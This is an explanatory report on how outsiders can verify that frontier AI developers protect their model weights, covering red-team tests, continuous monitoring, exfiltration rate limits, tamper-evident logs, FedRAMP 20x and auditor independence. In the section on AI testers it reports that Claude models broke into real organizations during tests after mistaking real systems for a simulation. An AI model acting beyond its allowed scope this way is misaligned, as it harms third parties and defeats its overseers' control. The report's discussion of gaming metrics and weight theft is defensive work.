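If even a weak team steals the weights in a test, that refutes a claim of SL5 security, provided the team started with no more access than the attacker in the claim could get. RAND's attacker classes are cumulative, so if ten people can steal the weights, the 1,000-person operation that SL5 is meant to withstand can too. If the verifier gave the team an administrator's account, the developer can reasonably ask whether a real attacker could have obtained one.

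A verifier can make up for some of a test team's weakness by giving it a head start. For example, it might assume that a state has already taken over one inference server and let the team start there. If the team still can't get the marker out, the developer has decent evidence that its inner defenses would stop a team of that skill, but a state with the same access would have more expertise.

A government's intelligence agency could imitate a real attacker more closely. Some cooperation has already happened in the other direction. An anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly secure government systems and found vulnerabilities (KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). But an agency that used its best secret methods against a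 developer would risk exposing them, so it would probably hold some back. Foreign governments also might not believe the result.

### Do scope limits spoil the test?

RAND advises developers to hire advanced outside red teams that can reasonably simulate the attackers they face. A common objection is that no lawful team can do this. Thieves can bribe an engineer, threaten the engineer's family or break into a supplier, and they don't have to stop after six months. A developer can also skew the test in its favor by forbidding the attack routes it is most worried about.

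The objection is right about what a failed test proves. CISA writes that regular assessments and audits rarely identify or test the paths between organizations, because of network ownership, legal agreements and suppliers that reveal little about their systems. State attackers value those paths. Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' software after its direct attacks had, by Anthropic's account, failed. A test that covered only software Anthropic wrote would have missed this route.

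But the limits don't weaken the evidence from a successful attack. If a team reaches the marker without bribing anyone, a thief who can also bribe people has at least as good a chance. An unrealistically restricted test can therefore still refute a security claim, and it can mislead only when the team fails.

The verifier can also give the team what a forbidden method would have produced. If the rules forbid bribery, an employee who knows about the exercise can play the bribed engineer and do what the team asks, within limits. If a supplier won't allow an attack on its systems, the team can start from the supplier's connection to the developer. Developers could also write permission for such attacks into their contracts with suppliers, and DORA provides for including banks' technology suppliers in tests.

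This reply is incomplete. Telling an employee to play along shows how much damage a bribed engineer could do, but not how hard it is to find an engineer who would take a bribe or whether colleagues would report the approach. The verifier needs other evidence on those questions, such as how the developer vets its staff. The exercise report should list every forbidden method and state whether the team received a substitute for it. A route with no substitute is untested, and the developer shouldn't count the team's failure as evidence about it.

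### Testing by AI agents

Serious attack tests have been rare largely because skilled people are expensive. AI agents changed this in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Mozilla had used a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Yildirim describes a hacker who reportedly used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100 over several weeks. Cathedral's agents took less than a day to find a way in.

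None of these figures shows that an agent could do what CISA's team did. Finding a flaw in a browser is different from staying hidden in a network for five months, and breaking into 100 business websites isn't much like getting past the defenses around a leading developer's weights. But agents are good enough for a developer to use them to attack its own systems every week and after every major change, instead of waiting a year for a human team.

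Frequent tests would be most useful for finding accidental openings, such as a new research cluster connected to the wrong network. They are less useful for showing that attacks rarely succeed. A developer could easily run 299 attempts with agents, but if the same model makes all of them, it may miss the same weakness every time. Because the attempts aren't independent, the developer can't use the table to claim a success rate below 1%. Using several different models would help somewhat, as would adding human teams, which can also talk their way past a receptionist.

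AI testers need limits they can't cross by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into real organizations in three incidents during its own tests, according to Chowdhary. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the company had told the model it was in a simulated environment with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

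That mistake would be far more serious next to real weights, because an agent that believes everything around it is a simulation might copy the actual model along with the marker. Written rules of engagement aren't enough to prevent this. Before the agent starts, the verifier should check that the network physically limits it to sending only the marker, and only to the verifier's own machine. The agent can't test the developer's usual outbound limits on a network restricted this way, so a human team would have to test those separately.

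Attackers can use AI agents too, so a clean test result goes out of date sooner. Even if a developer's systems have not changed since the test, a thief can later attack them with a better model than the testers had. A report on an AI-run test should name the model, the date and the number of attempts, and the developer should repeat the test when a much stronger model comes out.

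## Continuous monitoring under NIST SP 800-137

The results of attack tests and control assessments go out of date, and SP 800-137 is NIST's guide to keeping the evidence current between tests and assessments. Monitoring evidence is harder to make convincing to an outsider because the developer runs the monitoring.

### The six steps

In SP 800-137, Dempsey and colleagues set out six steps. For a developer protecting its weights, they might go like this:

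1. Define a strategy. The developer's leaders decide how much risk they will accept and what they need to know to stay within it.
2. Establish a program. Staff choose what to measure, how often to check each control and how to collect the data.
3. Implement it. Software counts the accounts that can read the weights, and people check what software can't, such as whether guards search bags at the door.
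4. Analyze and report. Staff work out what the data mean and send the results to whoever has to make a decision.
5. Respond. The developer fixes a weakness, stops the activity that causes it, shares the risk with someone else or accepts it.
6. Review and update. The developer drops measures that turned out to be useless and adds new ones for new systems and threats.

Dempsey and colleagues think that having a plan to act on the data is at least as important as collecting it. CISA's red team spent months undetected in a federal agency partly because staff didn't always read the alerts their software produced.

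The people who read the monitoring results work for the organization. In SP 800-137's examples, network administrators watch dashboards that refresh every minute, and the authorizing official gets a full report every month. The assessors can also be the organization's employees, because they need to be independent only of the system's operation.

Monitoring also can't replace an assessment. Dempsey and colleagues compare collecting measurements from unassessed controls to using a broken scale. The script described earlier reported 40 accounts and missed 600 researchers. If the developer ran it every day, every report would repeat that mistake.

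### How often to check each control

The guide lets the organization decide how often to check each control and lists criteria for the decision. One is volatility, or how often a control is likely to change. Computer settings change constantly, so Dempsey and colleagues suggest checking them often, preferably with software. Procedures for screening new staff change rarely and need checking less often.

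Parts of the same control can need different monitoring schedules. AC-2, the control on managing accounts, requires an organization to define its account types, which may then stay the same for years. It also requires the organization to close accounts when people leave, which happens often.

Organizations should also check more often if a system is especially sensitive, if a control does a critical job (as a firewall does), or if an earlier assessment found a weakness that remains unfixed. New information about threats or software flaws can also justify more frequent checks. Some events, such as a security incident or a major change to the system, call for an immediate check regardless of the schedule. Either of these two events can also make an audit's conclusion lapse.

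These criteria suit weights fairly well, but they leave out how long a theft takes, unless the organization counts that as information about threats. For weights, that time should probably be the first criterion, since a check can't stop a theft that has already finished. SP 800-137 also advises an organization with fewer resources to consider adjusting how often it checks, so a developer could halve its checks during a busy quarter and still be following the guide.

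### Checking the monitoring program

A separate NIST guide, SP 800-137A, *Assessing Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) Programs* (Dempsey, Pillitteri et al., 2020), describes how to evaluate an organization's monitoring strategy, procedures, reporting and response to risk. Either the organization or an independent assessor can conduct the evaluation, and the results should be consistent whoever conducts it.

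An SP 800-137A assessment could reveal that nobody at an AI developer monitors the research machines, or that alerts go to an engineer who has left the company. But it examines how the monitoring program is set up and run, not the program's results or technology, and the guide doesn't call for assessing individual controls. A developer could therefore do very well on the assessment while a thief was copying its weights.

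The "defect checks" described earlier come from NIST's IR 8011 series, and a 2025 draft identifies controls that automated tests can check. Software can check the accounts with access to the weights, the settings on the inference servers and the speed limit on outbound traffic. It can also confirm that two people clicked "approve" on a request, but not that either of them read it.

An outsider can use this distinction without understanding the tests in detail. If a developer relies on a yearly interview to check something software could check every hour, it should have to explain why.

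### Five measures for weights

Dempsey and colleagues give examples of what an organization might measure, including the number of unauthorized access attempts and the number of employees who are up to date on security training. A developer could report both every month, and outsiders would still learn little about how well it protects its weights. The following five measures relate more closely to the routes a thief would use.

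| Measure | What a good result would show | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts able to read the weights | Few people and programs could copy them | Count only direct permissions, or put many people behind one shared account |
| Approvals bypassed | Staff follow the two-person rule | Approve requests afterward, or give blanket approval in advance |
| Unexplained configuration changes | Nobody has quietly weakened the defenses | Explain every change as "routine maintenance" |
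| Outbound data volume | A full copy probably hasn't left over the network | Leave out some connections, or set the normal level too high |
| Time to notice a planted test event | The alarms work and somebody responds | Warn the staff, or build an alarm that recognizes only the test |

The developer should report the highest number of accounts that had access at any one time during the period. If it reported only the number on a single day, it could remove 200 accounts the day before and restore them the day after. The count should include everyone who can reach the weights indirectly, as the 600 researchers could.

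A report of no bypassed approvals might mean that everybody follows the two-person approval rule, or that the emergency password leaves no record. The report is more useful if it also gives the number of approvals and how long they took. If the second person usually approves within four seconds, the rule adds little protection. An increase in reported bypasses can be good news if the developer has just started recording them properly, so outsiders shouldn't punish a developer for every bad number, or it will stop looking for problems.

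The date of the explanation for a configuration change helps show whether staff followed the change process. An engineer who files a request on Monday and changes a firewall on Tuesday has probably followed it. If the explanation comes three weeks after the change and two days before the report, someone may have added it to make the records look complete.

Outbound volume is hard to interpret because a developer's service sends out a great deal of text. Suppose it sends its users 100 billion words a day, or about 600 gigabytes. A thief who hid two terabytes of weights in this traffic over ten days would increase it by a third, which the developer should notice. Over 100 days, the increase would be only about 3%, which could be mistaken for normal variation. The developer can make such a theft much harder to hide by measuring each group of machines separately. The machines that store the master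 copies have no reason to send anything to the internet, so even a small amount of traffic from them is suspicious.

None of the five would reveal that an engineer with permission to read the weights had copied them to a disk and carried it out of the building.

### How fast two terabytes can leave

How often a developer should check its outbound traffic depends on how fast someone could send the weights out. A two-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) takes about 44 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second and about 185 days at one megabit a second.

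A monthly check will usually miss a theft at the higher speed. The theft takes less than two days, so if it starts at a random time, the chance of a check during it is only about 6%. At the lower speed, a monthly check will always happen before the thief has copied a sixth of the file.

| Time between checks | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% chance of a check during the theft | Always a check, with at most 16% of the file gone |
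| 7 days | 26% chance | Always a check, with at most 4% gone |
| 1 day | Always a check, with at most 54% gone | At most 0.5% gone |
| 1 hour | Always a check, with at most 2% gone | At most 0.02% gone |

The table assumes that every check detects the theft and that somebody stops it at once. Staff need time to investigate, so the theft has to take longer than the time between checks plus the time to respond. A developer that checks every 30 days and needs 14 more to respond needs a limit of about 4.2 megabits a second, so that the theft takes at least 44 days. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the limit has to be about one megabit a second.

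The limit must also apply to the connections combined. If a developer has ten connections and limits each to one megabit a second, a thief who uses all ten could copy the weights in under 19 days.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists limits on outbound traffic among the controls on the company's model weights. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it expected these limits eventually to be so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. This is the right aim, because low limits give even a mediocre monitoring team time to notice a theft.

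To judge the limits, an outsider would need to know the maximum speed allowed, the time between checks and any exceptions. Some of these may be among the caveats that Anthropic blacked out. Anthropic could reasonably keep the exact speed secret and let a verifier confirm that stealing all the weights would take, say, at least three times as long as the company needs to detect and stop the theft.

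### Why silence is weak evidence

The developer owns the sensors, decides where to put them and chooses what to report. It may also miss an intruder, because skilled attackers try to look like ordinary users and may be able to turn off the alarms on a machine they control.

A year without a reported intrusion should reassure an outsider more if the monitoring was likely to catch an intruder. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a skilled intruder has been in the developer's network this year. A year with no reported intrusion should lower that estimate to about 8% if the monitoring would catch such an intruder one time in five, and to about 1% if it would catch them nine times in ten. Both figures assume that the developer would report an intruder it caught. If it would not, the estimate should stay at 10%.

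Outsiders therefore need to know the detection rate and have some reason to believe the developer isn't hiding or changing the results. Several remedies each help with part of this.

### Planted test events

A verifier can measure the detection rate by planting harmless events that should trigger an alarm. For example, an unapproved account could try to read a dummy file stored beside the weights, or someone could change a firewall setting and see whether anyone asks about it. A machine next to the weights could also send random data to the verifier at one megabit a second, which directly tests whether monitoring would detect the slow theft in the table. The verifier should choose the dates and record the times so that the developer can't plant easy events or adjust the results.

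Planted test events are much cheaper than a full red-team exercise, so the verifier can run many of them. If the defenders catch all 52 events planted in a year, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the defenders would miss at most about 6% of similar events. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and it may not apply to an intelligence agency's attack, which could look nothing like the verifier's tests. The verifier should keep inventing new kinds of event, since the staff will learn to recognize the old ones. A failure is easier to interpret than a success, because if nobody notices a crude test for three weeks, a subtle thief would probably have gone unnoticed too.

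FedRAMP already does something similar on a large scale, although it tests whether companies answer urgent messages, not whether they notice intruders. It began these tests after warnings about an emergency in 2025 failed to reach cloud companies whose inboxes nobody maintained. In the first test, which it had announced in advance, FedRAMP contacted the providers of 635 cloud services in March 2026. *Testing Readiness* (FedRAMP, 2026) reports that 80% replied and that 93% of those met the deadline, so about three-quarters of the total replied in time.

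By July, companies could lose their certification for not responding. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services, or 99%, responded, though some were late. It publicly named the ten that didn't and gave their providers until August 4 to submit a plan for fixing the problem. Practice, repeated reminders and the threat of losing certification probably all contributed to the improvement. An AI developer might take planted events more seriously if failing them had a consequence.

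A quarter of certified services did not reply on time to an email announced in advance, which is a little alarming because presumably they had documented for compliance that someone was monitoring the inbox.

### Tamper-evident records

Planted events don't stop a developer from editing its records after something goes wrong, but tamper-evident records make such editing detectable. Software computes a short fingerprint of each log entry, and each new fingerprint also depends on the one before it. If someone changes or deletes an old entry, every fingerprint after it comes out different.

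The developer could still rewrite the whole log and recompute all the fingerprints. To prevent this, it sends the latest fingerprint to the verifier at fixed times, perhaps every hour. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the log. Months later, the verifier can ask for the entries from a particular day and check that they match the fingerprint it received at the time. If there are several verifiers, they should compare fingerprints, because a dishonest developer could keep two logs and show different verifiers different logs.

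This would be valuable after a suspected theft. Microsoft couldn't work out how hackers had obtained its signing key, partly because it no longer had the logs. The developer therefore also needs to promise to keep the entries for a long time, since a fingerprint can prove that a log is missing or altered but can't restore it.

A tamper-evident log can be false or incomplete. It will pass every check even if a sensor recorded the wrong thing or an intruder turned off logging before reading the weights. Having the machine write "still running" every minute can help reveal when logging was turned off, because a 40-minute gap would then need an explanation.

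### Hardware attestation

The verifier may also want to know what software a machine is running, since altered software could produce false logs. With hardware attestation, a chip in the machine takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a secret key that the machine's owner can't easily extract. The verifier compares the fingerprint with the one for the approved software. The verifier also sends a new random number each time, which the chip includes in what it signs, so that the developer can't reuse an old signed fingerprint.

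A correct answer is good evidence that the machine started with the approved software, but that software may still have flaws that an attacker could exploit after startup. The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Commercial chips aren't built to resist physical attacks, so someone with physical possession of the machine might be able to extract the key.

Unenrolled machines are a bigger problem. Even if 10,000 servers pass attestation, the results don't tell the verifier about a forgotten research server that also has a copy of the weights. Attestation works best with an independent count of the machines, for example from purchase records or a walk through the data center.

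### Direct data feeds

A developer could send its monitoring data straight to a verifier, with no chance to edit it first. The simplest feed might come from a counter on each outbound connection that the verifier owns and seals, and that records only the number of bytes sent. It would not reveal research or customers' messages. Even an intruder who controlled every server in the building would have to send the weights past the counter, unless someone carried them out on a disk.

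A more detailed feed could include access logs and configuration changes, but a thief could use it to learn where the weights are and which alarms are broken. Data could also leave the building through the feed, so it should run over a slow connection, and its speed limit should count toward the total in the timing calculation.

Continuous monitoring also requires someone to review the data. *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined how four federal departments and agencies monitored eight of their cloud systems. They fully monitored only three. The State Department couldn't show that it had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for one of its two systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs required audit logs to be collected from all cloud systems, but produced no evidence that it had collected or reviewed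 them for either of the two that GAO examined.

GAO acknowledges that eight systems are too few to estimate how common this is across the government. But most of the agencies believed they were monitoring their systems continuously, and they had more reason to read the reports than most outsiders would, because their own data were at risk. A regulator that asks an AI developer for a direct feed should first decide who will read it, what will prompt that person to act, and whether anyone will be on duty at weekends. If nobody reads the feed between Friday evening and Monday morning, a 44-hour theft could be over before anyone notices.

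### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced FedRAMP 20x, an initiative that is testing the use of repeated, machine-readable evidence with companies. According to GAO, the initiative aims to cut the time for approving a cloud service by up to half and to have companies produce security data automatically. Companies report on Key Security Indicators, which describe results that a secure service should achieve, instead of writing long descriptions of their controls.

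FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes an indicator for making changes by redeploying version-controlled resources, where reasonable, instead of altering running machines. This makes unexplained changes much easier to find, because software can compare each machine with the approved version, and any difference is a change somebody made outside the process.

During the pilots, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required companies to repeat automated checks at least every seven days and to check everything else at least every three months. The current rules, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), also require companies to give an Ongoing Certification Report to "all necessary parties" every three months. These intervals are too long for catching a thief, though they may be fine for an agency deciding whether to keep using a service. A weekly check has a 26%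 chance of happening during the 44-hour theft, and a thief limited to one megabit a second could have copied half of the file by the time a quarterly report came out.

The evidence still passes through the company. Independent assessors must examine all the Key Security Indicators at least once a year for certifications in Classes B to D, but they give their summaries to the company, which puts them in its own package. FedRAMP forbids the company to change the meaning of the summaries and requires the assessors to verify that their findings are included. This is a sensible protection for the yearly assessment, but it doesn't cover the weekly checks, where the agency has to trust the company's software unless an assessor has examined it.

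The first pilot ran from April to September 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP reviewed only 13 because demand was higher than it had expected. Although the evidence was machine-readable, people apparently still needed quite a while to review it. GAO puts the number of approvals at 12.

The second pilot covered services of moderate sensitivity and ended in March 2026 with 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) found that companies could build the automated checks into tools they already used, and that reviews went faster when the company had clearly defined what would count as a failure and the assessor had read the code behind the checks. Outsiders should ask AI developers for a clear definition of failure and for an assessor who reads the code. Without the definition, a check can't fail, and an assessor who had read the script that counted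 40 accounts might have noticed that it ignored training jobs.

Assessors, however, didn't know how deeply to test or how much to cover, so automation has not solved this old problem with SP 800-53A. FedRAMP also found that showing results over time made users more confident in a company's security. That confidence is justified only if the results are accurate, and a check that can't fail will also show 12 months of passing results. Some indicators confused participants because they were really FedRAMP's own administrative requirements, and FedRAMP removed ten of these in its 2026 rules.

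In early November 2026, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to receive a full FedRAMP 20x certification in Class C, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Seven services had the new entry-level Class A certification. Another 12 had pilot certifications in Class B, and about 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had pilot certifications in Class C. Nearly 100 products had started the process, including at least one from Anthropic.

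Nobody had a 20x certification in Class D, the level for the most sensitive systems. On October 15, FedRAMP (2026) asked for comments on the requirements for a Class D pilot. Weights that a foreign intelligence agency wants seem to belong at or above that level, so the trial hasn't yet covered the kind of system that matters most for protecting model weights.

The results so far concern whether companies can produce this evidence and whether reviewers can use it. They don't compare break-ins at 20x companies with those at other companies, and it is too early to expect that. FedRAMP says it doesn't even have the data to show properly how widely agencies use the pilot services.

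It still helps that developers of some of the strongest models are taking part in FedRAMP. OpenAI has had to set up automated checks for ChatGPT, and it could run similar checks on the machines that hold its weights. But a FedRAMP certification covers a product that agencies use, and doesn't have to cover the clusters where the developer trains its next model. An outsider should check which machines the passing indicators for ChatGPT or Claude describe before drawing conclusions about the weights.

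## Who does the checking, what they may see and what they publish

Anyone who checks a developer's security thoroughly learns where the weights are and how a thief might reach them, so developers have good reason to limit what a verifier sees and publishes. But outsiders can't put much trust in a verifier who saw very little or who has a reason to withhold bad news.

### Four kinds of verifier

An internal audit team works for the developer but reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. In principle it can see everything, including code, logs and incident records, without sending any of it outside the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, write that traditional IT auditing skills apply well to checking how a company protects its weights. A board that wants the truth could learn a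 lot from such a team, but outsiders would learn less because the auditors work for the company they are judging. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance.

A developer can also hire an outside firm. Many experienced firms assess ordinary computer security, and most have customers outside AI. The firm sees what its contract allows, and it probably hopes to be hired again, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen ended up checking work it had helped design.

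Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI might struggle to keep each client under that limit, because there are few frontier developers.

To make paid auditors more reliable, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit supervisory body with government backing. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether they reach the same conclusion. They model the body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal. That board's inspectors still find auditors completing checklists without careful scrutiny, so supervision helps but does not fully solve the problem.

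Someone other than the developer could also pay for an audit, such as an insurer, a regulator or an industry-wide fund. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one arrangement because there is little evidence about which works best. They are more worried about finding enough qualified people. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies they might audit. They would bar lead auditors from owning such shares directly, but would let other team members who own shares take part if they disclosed them.

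The last possibility is a government team, which doesn't need the developer's business and may know about secret attack methods. But governments struggle to match private salaries, and they have interests of their own. FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High partly because agencies were already using it, and a government that relied on a developer's models could face the same pressure. Other countries might also doubt the team's findings.

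| Verifier | Access | Independence | Skill | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Low | Knows the systems, may lack specialists | Low, since little leaves the company |
| Firm the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate at best | Good for ordinary security, less tested on AI | Moderate, since another company holds sensitive findings |
| Accredited auditor under a supervisory body | Set by common rules | Higher, especially if someone else pays | Checked, but qualified people are scarce | Moderate, and the supervisor may hold the findings too |
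| Government team | Set by law or agreement | No commercial ties, but political interests | May know secret attack methods, hard to staff | Spies target governments too, and agencies may share what they learn |

Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which an employee leads the audit and brings in outside specialists, but only insiders see the most sensitive material. Anyone outside the company who reads the result should ask which conclusions the specialists reached themselves.

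### Keeping the verifier from becoming the leak

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of risk in giving outside evaluators access to closed models, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that stays open after the work ends. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research organization, and Google supported the project. AI developers have an interest in keeping outsiders' access narrow, but the risks are real, because a spy could bribe an auditor who has access to the weights or hack the auditor's account.

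A verifier checking security rarely needs to read the weights. It can use a marker file in their place and study the logs in the developer's offices without copying anything. It needs more access to systems than to models, whereas evaluators who study a model's behavior may need to see its inner workings.

The findings are harder to protect, because a list of unfixed weaknesses is valuable to a thief wherever the verifier keeps it. Developers can divide the work so that no single auditor knows every weakness, but then nobody may notice an attack route that crosses from one auditor's area into another's. Brundage and colleagues propose making one lead auditor responsible for checking that the parts fit together. That auditor would know enough to be a target, so the developer would have good reason to insist on background checks and to require that the report never leave the building.

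Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw a negative conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. This is stricter than SP 800-53A, where a finding of "other than satisfied" can mean either a weakness or a lack of information. The stricter rule seems right for outsiders, who otherwise can't tell a cautious developer from one with something to hide.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

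Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They are easy to confuse with RAND's Security Levels (SLs), which rate defenses by how capable an attacker they could stop. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with high confidence, that a developer has reached only SL2.

The levels cover all the risks of a frontier AI company, including misuse and unexpected behavior. For the security of weights, they come to roughly this:

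| Level | Time and estimated cost | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Basic failures of security controls, sloppiness, policies that staff ignore | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
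| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and changes that undermine earlier findings | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion among several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even by a determined and well-funded company | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

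Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

In one example, a developer's documents listed 40 approved accounts, but 600 researchers could reach the weights through training jobs. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, so would probably accept the figure of 40. An AAL-2 auditor looks for direct evidence and would have a good chance of discovering the wider access if the training system was in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system, so the developer couldn't keep the training system out of the audit. AAL-4 is for a developer that would deliberately hide a cluster from auditors entitled to see it.

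When a developer announces an "AAL-1 audit", outsiders may learn nothing about the security of its weights. At this level, auditors mostly look for dangerous abilities by sending test requests to several versions of a model, sometimes with its safety filters switched off. They could do this thoroughly and still not notice someone copying the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be correct about the part it examined but misleading about the company. In one of their examples, a company protects its public service well but leaves the storage for its weights comparatively exposed.

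AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 is too low to be much use for judging weight security. AAL-2 is a sensible goal if outsiders are mainly worried about carelessness, but its auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and an outsider who suspects fraud would need at least AAL-3.

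Money is probably not the main obstacle to AAL-2. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue. The higher levels also need technology to confirm that a company has disclosed everything. Brundage and his colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible at the start of 2026, even though Brundage had an interest in being optimistic because his institute, AVERI, works on AI auditing.

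### Conclusions that lapse

Under one proposal, auditors would state the conditions their conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them stopped being true. The developer would report planned changes, and software would look for unreported ones. After a change, the developer couldn't cite the old conclusion as current until an auditor had reviewed the change.

An auditor's claim that the weights are safe might remain valid only while the developer adds no new building or cloud provider, doesn't raise the limit on outbound traffic, and gives no new group of people or programs read access. Suppose an auditor finishes on March 1 and the developer copies the weights to a new data center on March 20. The findings about the old buildings could still be valid, but the claim that the weights are safe would lapse on March 20 because a thief could now steal them from the new data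 center.

The method is hard to apply because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, nobody agrees on how large a change has to be before it matters. Leading developers add computers constantly, so a strict rule, under which small changes suspend the auditor's conclusion, might leave them without a valid conclusion for most of the year. A loose rule would let them make many small changes that together ruin the defenses. As a compromise, the auditor could approve a standard design for new clusters in advance. A cluster that followed the design would need only a quick check, and any other new cluster would suspend the conclusion.

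A lapse should also be public. Otherwise, a customer who sees the March certificate on a developer's website in June may not know that it has lapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the supervisory body run a public register showing who audits each developer and what the auditor last concluded.

### The industry's case for tailored assessments

Developers generally prefer a looser approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, argues for "fit-for-purpose" assessments, in which the developer brings in outsiders at the times and to the depth that seem likely to produce useful results. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers testing of models' abilities and safeguards and explicitly excludes broader auditing and legal compliance, but much of the reasoning would also apply to the security of weights.

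It says that outsiders can confirm the developer's own results, test its claims by different methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks. For weights, an assessor might repeat some of the developer's access tests to confirm its results, or have a red team try to obtain the marker file as a different kind of test. An outside expert might instead help the developer build better defenses, which could improve security more than either test but would give outsiders no independent evidence.

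The case for tailoring assessments to each developer is fairly strong. A company's own staff know its systems best, few outside organizations can do this work well, and no settled technical standards exist. Repeating every test takes time and can expose secrets. A developer whose models are nowhere near having dangerous abilities shouldn't have to pay for the same scrutiny as one whose models could help build a biological weapon. A fixed national checklist written in 2026 might also be obsolete by the time auditors learned to use it.

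Brundage and colleagues also want methods to vary and worry about audits turning into checklists. But they would let the auditor choose the methods and widen the investigation when something looks wrong. The Forum's report leaves more of the choice to developers, though it lists independent judgment among the features of a good assessment.

As with SP 800-53A, the freedom to tailor an assessment helps a dishonest developer as much as an honest one. Outsiders could accept a tailored assessment if the assessor had the final say over its scope and explained publicly why that scope fitted the risk. They would have little reason to believe a good result if the developer chose the scope and could also keep the result private.

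### How much to publish

A security team can reasonably object that a detailed public report would help thieves. If it disclosed that the alarm on one storage cluster had been broken since May, attackers would know which cluster to target. But a statement as vague as "an independent firm has reviewed our security" could describe either a six-month test attack on every system or an afternoon spent reading policies.

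The facts that would help an attacker are often different from those an outsider needs to decide whether to trust the developer. An attacker wants to know which server is unpatched, which employee can override the two-person rule and how much traffic passes without an alarm. The outsider mostly wants to know what the verifier examined, for how long, with what freedom and what the result was. Publishing that a red team worked for six months gives a thief little help. It is harder to decide whether to publish facts that matter to both, such as the existence of a system that nobody tested.

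Layered reporting deals with many of these. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The auditor's statement is important because a developer could otherwise summarize a damning report with a few accurate and flattering sentences.

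A public summary should cover at least the following. The examples are invented.

- **Claim:** Ten professional criminals with $1 million and six months could not have copied the weights of Models A and B.
- **Boundary:** The audit covered all storage and public inference servers, but not one research system that also holds copies.
- **Methods:** The auditor tested access through ordinary accounts and training jobs, and a red team tried to take a marker file. Nobody tested the cloud provider's buildings.
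- **Depth:** Software checked all 3,000 accounts, and people studied 30 of them closely.
- **Dates:** Testing ran from March 1 to August 31, and the conclusion lapses if the developer adds a data center.
- **Limits:** The developer did not let the auditor see its emergency access records.
- **Unresolved findings:** Two serious weaknesses remain, one of them for over 90 days.

This summary would reflect badly on the developer, since the untested research system and the missing records make its claim very doubtful. A thief could also learn from it that a research system might be worth attacking. The developer could delay publication while it fixed the problem, but the delay should have a deadline so that developers can't postpone bad reports forever, and the summary should mention the delay.

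Someone also has to decide whether the redactions are reasonable. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment publicly on whether the redacted parts matter to any disagreement they have with the company. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks for their comments within 30 days. This is a good way for the public to benefit from information it can't see.

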